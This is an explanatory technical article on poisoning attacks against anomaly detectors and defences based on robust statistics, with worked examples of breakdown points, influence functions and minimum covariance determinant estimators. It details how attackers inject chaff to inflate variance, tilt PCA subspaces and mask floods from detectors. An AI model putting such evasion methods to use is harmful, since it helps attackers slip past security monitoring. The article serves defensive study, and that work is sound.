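# Robust statistics and ensembles as defenses against the poisoning of anomaly detectors

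## Anomaly detectors that learn from data an attacker can touch

Anomaly detection is the task of finding events that differ markedly from a system's normal behavior, such as a burst of network traffic, a card payment from an unusual place, or a pressure reading that no healthy pump produces. Attacks are rare, and the next one may look nothing like the last, so a defender seldom has enough labelled examples to train a program on attacks directly. An anomaly detector models normal events instead. In training, it fits a compact description of past data. It then scores each new event by how badly the event fits that description and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The training data are unlabelled, and the designer assumes that nearly all of them are normal or, in what *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) calls the one-class setting, that all of them are.

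Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data so that the trained detector errs in a way the attacker wants. It is practical mainly because detectors need retraining. Normal behaviour drifts as customers come and go and machines wear, so operators refit the model, often weekly, on recently recorded data. Anyone who can send traffic during that week can slightly influence the next model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of detectors in industrial plants, which engineers retrain on operating data. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor during retraining can get the detector to accept the same signal later. *WAPP* (2026) describes the same weakness in a web firewall that learns its rules from live requests, since the senders of those requests supply the training data.

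How the operator updates the model affects how long the damage lasts. Some detectors store old examples and reuse them at every update, so a single corruption carries into all later versions. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes this danger. Other detectors change only when engineers rebuild them from archived logs. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), research on industrial detectors has mostly studied continuous updating, although many operational systems are rebuilt from archives.

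### Five bad readings in a hundred

Suppose a detector monitors one network link and trains on 100 readings of traffic volume, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. It raises an alarm for any reading above 130, which is three standard deviations above the mean. A flood that raises a reading to 150 triggers the alarm.

Now let an attacker send extra traffic during five of the hundred training intervals, enough to bring each of those readings to 180. Traffic of this kind, which an attacker sends during training in order to distort the model, goes by the name of chaff. The other 95 readings stay as they were. The mean of the whole set rises only to 104, but the variance goes from 100 to

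0.95 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 80² = 95 + 304 = 399.

The standard deviation is now almost 20 and the threshold about 164, so the flood at 150 passes without an alarm. Most of the threshold's rise came from the variance, which averages the squared distances from the mean. If only the mean had changed, the threshold would have risen to 134 and the detector would still have caught the flood.

This poison is crude because readings of 180 would have set off last week's alarm, and a careful operator would have deleted them before retraining. A patient attacker keeps readings just under the current threshold, waits for retraining to raise it, and then increases them slightly. Nelson (2010) calls this the Boiling Frog method in the Berkeley dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

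### Three descriptions of normal

Real detectors watch many features at once, and the features move together. The Mahalanobis distance carries the idea of "so many standard deviations from the mean" over to that case. For an event *x*, with μ the mean of the training data and Σ their covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations),

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Suppose two features, bytes sent and bytes received, are both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. An event at (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean, which is unremarkable because busy machines are high on both features. An event at (2, −2) is just as far from the mean in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9. Separate alarms set at three standard deviations on each feature would miss it. But the attacker can now distort the correlations as well as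 the mean and the spread. If 5% of the training data is chaff at (4, −4), the Mahalanobis distance of (2, −2) drops from 8.9 to 2.0.

The PCA-subspace detector suits networks, where dozens of links rise and fall with the time of day. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, designed it for backbone operators. Traffic that enters a backbone at one site and leaves at another forms an origin-destination flow, but what operators can cheaply count is the total on each link, which mixes all the flows that cross it. Every ten minutes this gives one vector *y* of 41 or 49 link counts, depending on the network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variance, and the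 leading ones traced the daily rhythm. Lakhina and colleagues took the first four as the normal subspace. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *P*, and with the mean subtracted from *y*, the residual is whatever they fail to explain:

ỹ = (I − PPᵀ) y.

The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of ỹ exceeds a threshold, the Q-statistic, set so that normally distributed traffic would exceed it only with a small chosen probability. With that probability at 0.1%, the detector caught all nine large anomalies that a separate time-series method had found in one week of Sprint's European traffic, and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene, a US academic backbone, it caught five of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002 normal intervals.

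A PCA detector registers a surge in one flow only through the part of that flow's direction that lies outside the normal subspace. PCA picks directions of high variance, so the subspace leans towards flows that vary a lot, and Lakhina and colleagues observed that a surge of a given size is harder to detect in those flows. They were describing ordinary traffic, but an attacker can create the same condition by adding erratic chaff along a chosen flow. The chaff raises the flow's variance, the subspace tilts towards that flow at the next retraining, and a later flood along it leaves only a small residual. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 24% this way, with an average of 10% more traffic on the poisoned links.

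One-class methods draw a boundary around the training data and flag whatever falls outside. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a flexible boundary, and support vector data description fits a sphere. Nelson worked out the cost of poisoning a very simple member of this group, a sphere of fixed radius *R* around the mean of the training points. At each retraining the operator adds only the points that fell inside the sphere. The attacker therefore places points right at its edge, on the side that faces the target. To drag the centre a distance *D*, starting from *N* clean points, takes at least

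M ≥ N (e^(D/R) − 1)

poisoned points. With 1,000 clean points that comes to about 1,700 for one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,000 for three, even though the calculation hands the attacker every new data point once the attack begins. The exponential cost is good news for the defender, but it depends on never discarding old data, and a detector with so long a memory also stops following honest change.

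### Missed attacks, false alarms and the curve between them

A detector's false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that it misses. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal events on which it raises an alarm. Small FPRs still add up: a week holds 2,016 five-minute intervals, so an FPR of 1% means about twenty false alarms a week. Lowering the threshold trades one error for the other. In an early email-virus detector that Nelson helped to build, a one-class SVM missed at most 2% of viral messages but flagged between 16.5% and 18.5% of normal ones, too many for a practical filter, and the team had to add a second classifier behind it. (They never considered that someone might poison its training data, an oversight that Nelson credits with starting the later work.)

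The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between the two error rates by plotting the detection rate, 1 − FNR, against the FPR at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal event. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Poisoning can raise a detector's error rate without changing its AUC. In the single-link example, the chaff stretched the scale but kept the order of events, so a reading of 150 still scores higher than one of 110. The ROC curve and the AUC therefore stay the same, even though the FNR for floods of that size has risen from 0 to 100%. Tilting a PCA subspace does change the order, so it can lower the AUC. Experiments on poisoning should report both the AUC and the error rates at the threshold the detector sets.

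### What the attacker wants, knows and can afford

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. *Causative* attacks poison the training data, while *exploratory* ones only probe the finished model. *Integrity* attacks try to make the system miss attacks, and *availability* attacks try to cause false alarms, as when a merchant gets a security system to block a competitor's customers. *Targeted* attacks concern one event, such as a flood along one flow, and *indiscriminate* ones a broad class. NIST now uses "availability" for poisoning that degrades a model across the board. It includes the industrial attack meant to make real attacks go unnoticed, which Barreno and colleagues would call an integrity attack. Because the terms are used inconsistently, it is safer to ask whether an attacker wants missed attacks or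 false alarms.

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, and they prefer to err by overestimating this knowledge. In his backbone experiments, Nelson distinguishes three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random moments. A locally informed attacker watches the traffic at the point of entry and adds chaff when the volume is already high, which increases the variance more for the same amount of chaff. A globally informed attacker knows the present and future traffic on every link. Nobody could know this much, but Nelson includes the case to find the limits of the attack.

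An attacker's budget can take two forms. In Nelson's insertion model, the attacker controls a few data points completely, like a spammer who writes whole messages. The natural measure is the contamination fraction ε, the share of the training data that does not come from the normal source (5% in the example above). In the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the points, but only by a limited amount. Chaff on a backbone fits this model because the attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or discard anyone else's or falsify the link counters, and must not attract notice. The choice of model affects which guarantees apply. An attacker who adds a modest, constant amount of chaff in half of all intervals may raise total traffic by only a few per cent, but half of the data points are then contaminated, so a theorem that assumes a small ε no longer applies.

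Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in deep neural intrusion detectors by poisoning just 0.001% of the training data. A backdoor works only on inputs that carry a trigger, so the model can behave almost normally on other inputs. Planting a backdoor is a different aim from shifting a detector's overall model of normal traffic, and the 0.001% figure does not carry over to the detectors above.

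### Cleaning the data or tolerating them

Nelson and NIST both distinguish between removing the poison before training, called data cleaning or sanitization, and choosing a learner that tolerates it. To clean training data for spam filters, Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier with and without each candidate message and rejected the message if including it lowered accuracy on a labelled test set. An anomaly detector usually has no labelled test set. Outlier removal needs no labels, but it requires a trustworthy model of normal data to begin with, which a defender who suspects poisoning may not have.

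Tolerant learning keeps all the training data but limits the influence of any small part of it. Robust estimators replace the mean and variance with statistics that a minority of points cannot shift far. In the single-link example, the median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, rescaled to match a standard deviation. If the normal readings follow a bell curve, the five bad readings move the threshold from 130 to about 133, and the flood at 150 still sets off the alarm. Statisticians compare such estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its true value. Similarly, one-class boundaries can have an outlier allowance, a setting called ν that caps the fraction of training points the fit may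 leave outside. Ensembles train many models on different parts of the data or the features and combine their outputs by averaging or voting, in the hope that the poison will not affect enough of the models to change the result.

Cleaning and tolerance sometimes overlap. An estimator that ignores the most distant tenth of the data is cleaning as it fits. Voting can be used for either, since NIST lists one method in which models trained on subsets vote on which data to discard, and others in which the vote is the final prediction. Tolerance can also make a detector less effective on ordinary data. Nelson expects this generally of changes that harden a learner against the worst case, and found a small loss of this kind in a robust PCA detector that roughly halved the attacker's success.

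Several kinds of evidence bear on whether that trade is worth making, and they support different conclusions. A theorem, like the bound on the sphere, holds against every attacker who stays within its assumptions but guarantees nothing outside them. In a controlled poisoning experiment, researchers add known chaff to recorded data and compare the error rates before and after, which establishes cause and effect for the attacks they tried. Benchmarks run many detectors on many datasets, so they show whether a result depends on one network, but their contamination often consists of stray anomalies that no adversary chose. Measurements of real traffic show operators what they give up by using a defense on days without an attack, but nobody knows for certain which intervals were normal. To estimate false alarms, Nelson had to count readings close to a smoothed forecast as benign. The most demanding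 test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs to beat the defense with full knowledge of how it works. A successful attack refutes a claim of safety, but a failure doesn't rule out a better attack. Even Nelson's globally informed chaff was not an adaptive test of the robust detector, because Nelson had optimised it against ordinary PCA.

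## Breakdown point and influence function: how tolerance is measured

In the single-link example, replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and MAD kept the flood at 150 visible. Robust statistics, the study of estimators that still work when some of the data are wrong, has two standard measures of how much protection such a change provides. One is the breakdown point. The other is the influence function, which gives the effect of a very small amount of bad data, depending on where it lies. Both assume the same model of contamination.

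### The gross-error model

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the gross-error model in 1964. If F is the distribution of normal data, the training data come from

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εG.

Each data point is genuine, drawn from F, with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it comes from G, which can be any distribution. The original concern was blunders such as misplaced decimal points. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that it is normal for 5–10% of the values in a data set to be wrong. In an attack, the attacker chooses G, knowing both F and the estimator.

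Huber also showed that, when F is normal and G is symmetric, the hardest mixture to estimate is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails. The best estimator for it treats readings near the centre as the mean does and caps the effect of those further out. But symmetric contamination only makes the estimate noisier, and an attacker who wants floods to pass will put all the poison on one side. The optimality result doesn't hold then, although the model and the estimator are still useful.

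### Replacing readings until the estimate breaks

An attacker replaces *m* of *n* readings with any values they choose. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction *m*/*n* that lets them push the estimate beyond any bound.

Suppose ten readings from the link are 86, 91, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 109 and 114. The attacker replaces the 97 with 180, and then with 1,800. Next the attacker also changes the 91 and the 105 to 1,800, and finally does the same to the 99 and the 109. The 10% trimmed mean in the table drops the lowest and highest readings and averages the other eight.

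| Estimator | Clean | One at 180 | One at 1,800 | Three at 1,800 | Five at 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 108 | 270 | 611 | 950 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 100 | 102 | 102 | 528 | 952 |
| Median | 100 | 102 | 102 | 106 | 957 |
| Standard deviation | 8.3 | 26.5 | 538 | 821 | 896 |
| MAD (rescaled) | 7.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 1,250 |

In a set of ten readings, a single false one moves the mean by a tenth of its own size, so a large enough false reading can move the mean any distance. The mean and the standard deviation both have a breakdown point of 1/*n*, which goes to zero as the data set grows. The trimmed mean that discards one reading at each end tolerates one false reading but not two. An estimator that trims a fraction α from each end has a breakdown point of α. The median and the MAD break down only when half of the readings are false.

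A measure of spread can also fail by shrinking to zero. If the attacker sets five of the ten readings equal to a sixth, more than half of the data coincide and the MAD is zero. Any reading with a different value is then infinitely many MADs from the median, and the detector raises an alarm on nearly everything. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) calls this failure implosion and the opposite failure, which hides attacks, explosion.

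No translation-equivariant estimator of the centre can have a breakdown point above about one half. Translation-equivariant means that if every reading rises by *t*, so does the estimate. Suppose half the readings cluster around 100 and the other half are a copy of them shifted up by *t*. Either cluster could be the genuine one, and the estimator has the same data in both cases, so its estimate must be at least *t*/2 away from the truth in one of them. The attacker can make *t* as large as desired. David Donoho proved in 1982 that the exact limit is ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, as *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) recounts. The breakdown point means little without equivariance, since an estimator that always returns 100 never breaks down.

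A finite error can also ruin a detector. With an alarm at the median plus three rescaled MADs, the threshold on the clean readings is 122. One false reading raises it to 133, and three raise it to 148. If the attacker replaces a fourth reading, the 99, the threshold rises to 205 and a flood at 200 would pass, although neither the median nor the MAD has broken down. The mean and standard deviation give a threshold of 188 with one false reading at 180, so the robust pair at 40% contamination is worse than the classical pair at 10%.

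### The effect of a little poison

The influence function comes from Hampel's work in the late 1960s. Write T(F) for the value of an estimator when the data follow F, and δₓ for a distribution that puts everything at the single point *x*. Then

IF(x; T, F) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function (IF) as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. If a fraction ε of the data is poison at *x*, the estimate moves by roughly ε times IF(*x*). The largest absolute value of IF over all *x*, called the gross-error sensitivity, measures the damage per unit of poison when the attacker chooses the most damaging *x*.

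For the mean μ, the contaminated value is (1 − ε)μ + ε*x*, so the influence function is *x* − μ, a straight line without limit. The variance becomes (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(*x* − μ)², the same sum that gave 399 in the single-link example. Its derivative at ε = 0 is (*x* − μ)² − σ², and dividing by 2σ converts this to the standard deviation:

IF(x) = [(x − μ)² − σ²] / 2σ.

Doubling the distance of a distant poisoned reading roughly quadruples its effect on the standard deviation and only doubles its effect on the mean.

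For the median, suppose the poison lies anywhere above it. The new median is the point *t* that has half of the contaminated data below it, so (1 − ε)F(t) = ½ and F(t) is about ½ + ε/2. If the density of the data at the median is *f*(med), the median has to move by ε/(2*f*(med)) to pick up the extra ε/2. Hence

IF(x) = ± 1 / (2f(med)),

with the sign depending on the side. On a bell curve this is 1.25σ. Distance plays no part, so a false reading of 101 moves the median as much as one of 1,800. An attacker who wants to shift a median therefore has no need of conspicuous data.

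The MAD is the median of the readings' distances from their centre, the median. For symmetric data, the density of those distances is twice the density f of the readings, and a small shift in the centre has no first-order effect on the MAD. The formula for a median's influence function then gives ±1/(4f(med + MAD)). On a bell curve, after the usual rescaling to estimate σ, this is ±1.17σ, positive for poison more than one MAD from the centre and negative for poison closer in.

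A reading that is trimmed still affects the trimmed mean, because it takes the place of another reading that would have been dropped. In the ten readings, the genuine 114 stayed in the average because the false 180 was dropped instead. If *q* is the distance from the centre to the cut-off, the influence function rises linearly to *q*/(1 − 2α) at the cut-off and stays constant beyond it, so a more distant reading has the same influence as one at the cut-off. For 10% trimming of a bell curve, the gross-error sensitivity is 1.60σ.

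Hampel's approach also lets a statistician design an estimator by choosing its influence function first. An M-estimator of the centre is the value T that solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0 for some function ψ, and its influence function is proportional to ψ. The choice ψ(u) = u gives the mean, the sign of *u* gives the median, and a straight line that turns flat beyond ±*k* gives Huber's estimator. Hampel preferred a ψ that returns to zero, so that clear outliers have no effect. In one version it starts to fall at 4.5 MADs and reaches zero at 9.5. This works well against blunders, but an attacker who knows ψ can still place poison where its influence is greatest.

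Because it is a derivative, the influence function is only reliable for small ε. In the single-link example, it predicts that placing 5% of readings at 180 will raise the standard deviation by 0.05 × 315, or about 16, but the actual rise is 10. For the median, the predicted shift at 5% contamination is 0.63, close to the true 0.66. At 40%, the predicted shift is 5.0 and the true shift is 9.7. At 50%, the predicted shift is still only 6.3, while the true shift has no limit. Statisticians report the breakdown point as well because the influence function does not show when an estimator will break down.

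### Many features at once

The median can be generalized to several dimensions in more than one way. Taking the median of each feature separately can give a point that resembles none of the data. For the three points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it gives (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form. The spatial median is the point *m* with the smallest total distance to the data, Σ‖xᵢ − m‖. In this example it is the triangle's centre, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Unless *m* lands on a data point, the unit vectors pointing from *m* to the data add up to zero. Each data point contributes one vector of length 1 however far away it is, so the influence function is bounded. The breakdown point is one half, because if *m* were far from a majority of genuine points, their unit vectors would all point in nearly the same direction and a minority could not cancel them. Rotating the data rotates the spatial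 median with it, but rescaling a single feature, say from bytes to kilobytes, can change the median's position relative to the data.

The classical covariance matrix is as fragile as the variance. Its influence function is (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ − Σ, which grows with the square of the distance between x and μ.

Principal components inherit this weakness. Let v₁, v₂, … be the principal directions, λ₁, λ₂, … the variances along them, and zₖ the position of the poison along vₖ, measured from the mean. First-order perturbation of the covariance matrix gives, for the leading direction,

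IF(x; v₁) = Σ_{k≥2} [z₁zₖ / (λ₁ − λₖ)] vₖ.

Poison that lies exactly along v₁, or exactly at right angles to it, doesn't tilt v₁ to first order, because one factor in every product z₁zₖ is zero. Poison with large components both along v₁ and at right angles to it tilts v₁ a lot. With variances of 100 and 4, a 1% share of poison at (30, 30) turns the leading direction by about 5 degrees. This fits the advantage that Nelson gave his locally informed attacker, who adds chaff when traffic is already high. On a network where the leading component follows total volume, z₁ is then large before the attacker has sent anything. The tilt is also greater when λ₁ and λₖ are close together, so a network is easier to poison when another pattern of variation is nearly as strong as the leading one.

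An obvious repair is to give distant points less weight. Maronna (1976), in *Robust M-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Scatter*, extended M-estimators to covariance this way and found that their breakdown point is at most 1/(*d* + 1) with *d* features, so they tolerate less contamination as the number of features grows.

The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. For data already centred at zero, the estimate V solves

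V = (1/n) Σ u(Dᵢ²) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where Dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance of point *i* computed with V itself, and *u* is a weight that falls with distance. Multiplying by V⁻¹ and adding up the diagonal shows that the contributions u(Dᵢ²)Dᵢ² must average exactly *d*, one unit for each direction. Suppose the weights keep every contribution below a cap K. An attacker can put a fraction ε of the points very far out along a single line. Together they contribute about εK in a direction that has room for 1, so if ε exceeds 1/K the estimate has to explode. The attacker can also put the poison at the centre, where it contributes nothing. The genuine points can then supply at most (1 − ε)K of the required *d*, and if ε exceeds 1 − *d*/K the estimate collapses. Raising K helps against the second attack and hurts against the first. The best compromise is K = *d* + 1, and both limits are then 1/(*d* + 1).

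*Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) shows that these upper bounds are the exact breakdown points, and traces the weakness mainly to contamination confined to a plane. Network traffic is exposed to this weakness because heavy chaff along one flow moves every poisoned interval in the same direction, which is close to the worst case. On a backbone with 41 links, the limit is 1/42, or 2.4%. A week has 1,008 ten-minute intervals, so an attacker with unlimited chaff would need to poison about 24 of them, or four hours of traffic.

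Other estimators have much higher breakdown points, but these are also limited. An affine-equivariant estimator gives equivalent answers when the features are rescaled, rotated or mixed, so it doesn't depend on the choice of units. Laurie Davies proved in 1987 that no such estimator of scatter can have a breakdown point above ⌊(*n* − *d* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, if no more than *d* points lie on any flat surface (a line for two features, a plane for three). The argument resembles the one for the centre, with a stretch in place of the shift. Any *d* points lie on some flat surface, and stretching the data at right angles to that surface leaves those points where they are. Suppose an attacker splits the remaining *n* − *d* points into two halves and replaces one half with a stretched copy of the other. The result could be the original data with one half poisoned, or the stretched data with the other half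 poisoned. The original and stretched data have very different spreads, but the poisoned data is the same in both cases.

The highest possible breakdown point for a week of data on 41 links is 48%. For a single day, with only 144 intervals, it is 36%, so an operator who retrains on short windows loses some protection. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a robust mean and covariance computed from the most tightly clustered subset of the data, reaches this maximum, but a high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a good detector. Rocke (1996) found in *Robustness Properties of S-Estimators of Multivariate Location and Shape in High Dimension* that S-estimators, as usually defined, can have a breakdown point near 50% in high dimensions and still fail to reject outliers.

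### Learned boundaries

Detectors that learn a flexible boundary have no obvious centre or spread whose breakdown could be measured. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, argue that breakdown points are worth comparing only between equivariant estimators, and note that attempts to extend the idea beyond location, scale and regression have not won general acceptance. The influence function is easier to apply to these detectors because it requires only that the output change smoothly with the data.

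Kernel methods, which include support vector machines, build a prediction function *f* from similarities between events. They choose the *f* that minimizes the average loss on the training data plus a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps *f* simple. In *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, Christmann and Steinwart (2004) gave conditions under which such classifiers have an influence function and under which that function is bounded. They treated support vector machines, kernel logistic regression, least squares and the AdaBoost loss as special cases.

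*Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) shows how the influence of a poisoned example (*x*, *y*) depends on the loss and the kernel. The only part of the influence function that depends on the example is the product of the slope of the loss at that example and a factor that depends on the kernel's representation of *x*. A Gaussian kernel keeps the second factor bounded because its similarity scores have a maximum. A polynomial kernel has no upper limit, so it does not guarantee this bound. The slope stays bounded only if the loss grows no faster than linearly, which is true of logistic loss but not squared error.

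A finite influence can still be large. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives an upper bound on influence of 2‖k‖∞|L|₁/λ, where ‖k‖∞ is the size of the kernel and |L|₁ is the steepest slope of the loss. With both equal to 1 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 2,000. To first order, 1% of poison could then move a prediction by up to 20, which is useless as a guarantee if predictions normally lie between −1 and 1. The true effect may be far smaller. The bound does show the tradeoff in choosing λ, since a small value lets the function follow the data closely, including the poison. These results concern learners with labelled examples or numerical targets, so they don't by themselves show how robust a one-class SVM is, since it has neither.

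### From estimation error to missed attacks

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) brought these ideas into computer security. In its model, a base station collects readings from *n* sensors, and an attacker controls *k* of them. Wagner's example is an office building that switches on the air conditioning when the average temperature passes a threshold. Someone who wants the building colder can hold a cigarette lighter under one sensor and raise the average past that threshold. Better cryptography would not help, because the sensor is working correctly and sends the temperature it measures. The weakness is the use of an average, which a single false reading can shift.

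Wagner calls a summary (*k*, α)-resilient if the worst attack on *k* sensors multiplies its typical error by no more than α. The attacker in this definition sees every reading before choosing which to change, and so is more dangerous than the random contamination of the gross-error model. The average, the sum, the minimum and the maximum all fail if the attacker captures a single sensor. The 5% trimmed average has a breakdown point of 0.05, and the median has a breakdown point of 0.5.

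He also warns that the breakdown point is informative only when the estimate could in principle go to infinity, which matters for much security data. If the base station clips every reading to the range from *l* to *u*, then *k* sensors can move the average by at most *k*(*u* − *l*)/*n*. Formally, the average no longer breaks down, but on a link whose readings can range from 0 to 1,000, five false readings in a hundred could still shift the mean by up to 50, five times the normal standard deviation in the single-link example.

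Wagner excludes tasks that search for a needle in a haystack. A fire alarm has to respond to the first sensor that detects smoke, but the median reading across a building would not register a fire until about half the sensors detected smoke. Anomaly detection is the same kind of search, so its scoring step must stay sensitive to a single event. Robust estimators belong in the training step, where the detector learns what normal traffic looks like.

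Neither the breakdown point nor the influence function measures how a change in the trained model affects which attacks cross the detection threshold. A 5-degree tilt of a principal direction can hide a flood if the tilt is towards the flow that the attacker will use, but may make no difference otherwise. When the single-link threshold computed from the median and the MAD rose from 130 to 133, the detector newly missed only the floods that fell between those values. An operator needs a controlled poisoning experiment to measure the false-negative rate.

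## Robust covariance for Mahalanobis-distance detectors

A group of outliers can inflate a Mahalanobis-distance detector's covariance matrix so much that their own distances look ordinary, an effect statisticians call masking. Outliers can also distort the fit so that genuine points look anomalous, which is called swamping.

Both happen in the two-feature example if chaff at (4, −4) makes up 20% of the training data. The chaff changes the correlation between bytes sent and received from 0.9 to −0.55. A distance of 2.72 can serve as a cutoff, since 97.5% of events fall below it in bell-shaped data with two features. The last column of the table uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), explained below.

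| Event | True mean and covariance | Ordinary estimates, 20% chaff | MCD, 20% chaff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff at (4, −4) | 17.9 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| Attack at (2, −2) | 8.9 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Busy machine at (2.4, 2.4) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

With the ordinary estimates, the chaff and the attack both pass, and the only alarm is a false one for the busy machine.

Moving the chaff further out would not expose it. Suppose a tight clump with share ε of the data lies at distance δ from the genuine centre. The mean moves εδ towards the clump, which leaves the clump (1 − ε)δ away, and the variance along that line is at least ε(1 − ε)δ². The clump's squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore at most

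(1 − ε)²δ² / [ε(1 − ε)δ²] = (1 − ε)/ε,

whatever δ is. At 5% contamination the distance can reach 4.4, but from 12% upwards it stays below 2.72.

Masking also occurs without an attacker. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* gives the example of 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements. MCD-based distances clearly flag seven wines as outliers, all of which the ordinary distances miss.

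### Finding the most concentrated points

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the MCD in 1984. It takes the *h* points out of *n* whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and uses their mean and covariance. The determinant measures the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance matrix describes, so these are the most tightly packed *h* points. Checking every subset is hopeless, since there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 75 points from 100. The method came into wide use only after 1999, when Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published an approximate algorithm, FAST-MCD. With *d* features, it works as follows:

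1. Draw *d* + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of all *n* points from that mean, and keep the nearest *h*.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those *h* points, and return to step 2.

Each further round of choosing the nearest *h* points and refitting is called a concentration step, or C-step. FAST-MCD takes two C-steps from each of many random starts, keeps the ten subsets with the lowest covariance determinants, and repeats C-steps on those until they stop changing.

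A C-step never raises the determinant. Let *m* and *S* be the mean and covariance of the current *h* points. The squared distances of those points average *d*, the dimension of the data. The new subset holds the nearest *h* points, so its average squared distance, still measured with *m* and *S*, is λ*d* for some λ ≤ 1. Now let *M* be the average of (*x* − *m*)(*x* − *m*)ᵀ over the new subset. The matrix *S*⁻¹*M* has trace λ*d*, so its *d* eigenvalues average λ. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so the product of those eigenvalues, which is det *M* / det *S*, is at most λᵈ and so at most 1. The new covariance is centered on the new subset's own mean instead of *m*, which cannot raise the determinant.

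The C-steps must stop because the number of subsets is finite, but they may stop at a subset that is only locally optimal, so the algorithm needs many starts. This also means that the MCD's high breakdown point is a property of the exact minimum, which FAST-MCD only approximates.

### Correcting the scale

The innermost *h* points are less spread out than the whole data set, so their covariance is too small. If α = *h*/*n*, the consistency factor that corrects this for bell-shaped data is

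c = α / F(q),

where *q* is the α-quantile of the chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom and *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with *d* + 2. For two features and α = 0.75, it is 1.86.

The factor is correct only if all the points left out were genuine. In the example with 20% chaff, most of the quarter left out is chaff, and the subset contains the inner 94% of the genuine points, so multiplying by 1.86 makes the covariance 1.5 times too large. The chaff doesn't directly affect the shape, but the inflated covariance makes the detector somewhat less sensitive.

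A reweighting step corrects most of this. It keeps every point whose robust distance is below the cutoff and recomputes the mean and covariance from those points. In the example, it keeps 99.6% of the genuine points and none of the chaff. The last column of the table shows the result.

Reweighting also recovers much of the estimator's statistical efficiency, which is its precision on clean data compared with the best possible estimator. With α = 0.5 and two features, the raw MCD estimates variances with an efficiency of 6%, so it needs about 17 times as much clean data as the ordinary covariance for the same precision. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 45.5% with two features, and from 20.5% to 82% with ten.

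The usual cutoff is the 97.5% point of the chi-square distribution, because squared Mahalanobis distances follow that distribution when the data are normal and the true mean and covariance are known. When the mean and covariance are estimated, the match is only approximate, and *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* warns that the cutoff often flags too many points. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) describes rescaling the squared distances so that their median equals the chi-square median. This corrects the overall scale but not a tail heavier than that of normal data. Even a perfectly calibrated 97.5% cutoff would raise about 50 false alarms a week with one observation every five minutes, so it suits screening training data better than live alarms.

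### Choosing *h* is a bet on ε

If more than *n* − *h* points are poisoned, every subset of *h* points contains at least one of them. For example, when three of the ten link readings from the table of estimators are replaced by 1,800, the MCD with *h* = 7 selects the seven genuine readings and puts the centre at 101. With *h* = 8, it has to include one false reading, and the centre rises to 313.

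Common choices for *h* are about half of *n*, which gives the highest breakdown point, and 0.75*n*, which gives better efficiency if ε is below a quarter. For a week of ten-minute intervals, *h* = 0.75*n* leaves out 252 intervals, so an attacker would have to poison more than 42 hours of traffic to break the estimate. The M-estimators described earlier could fail after four hours of poisoned traffic on a network with 41 links.

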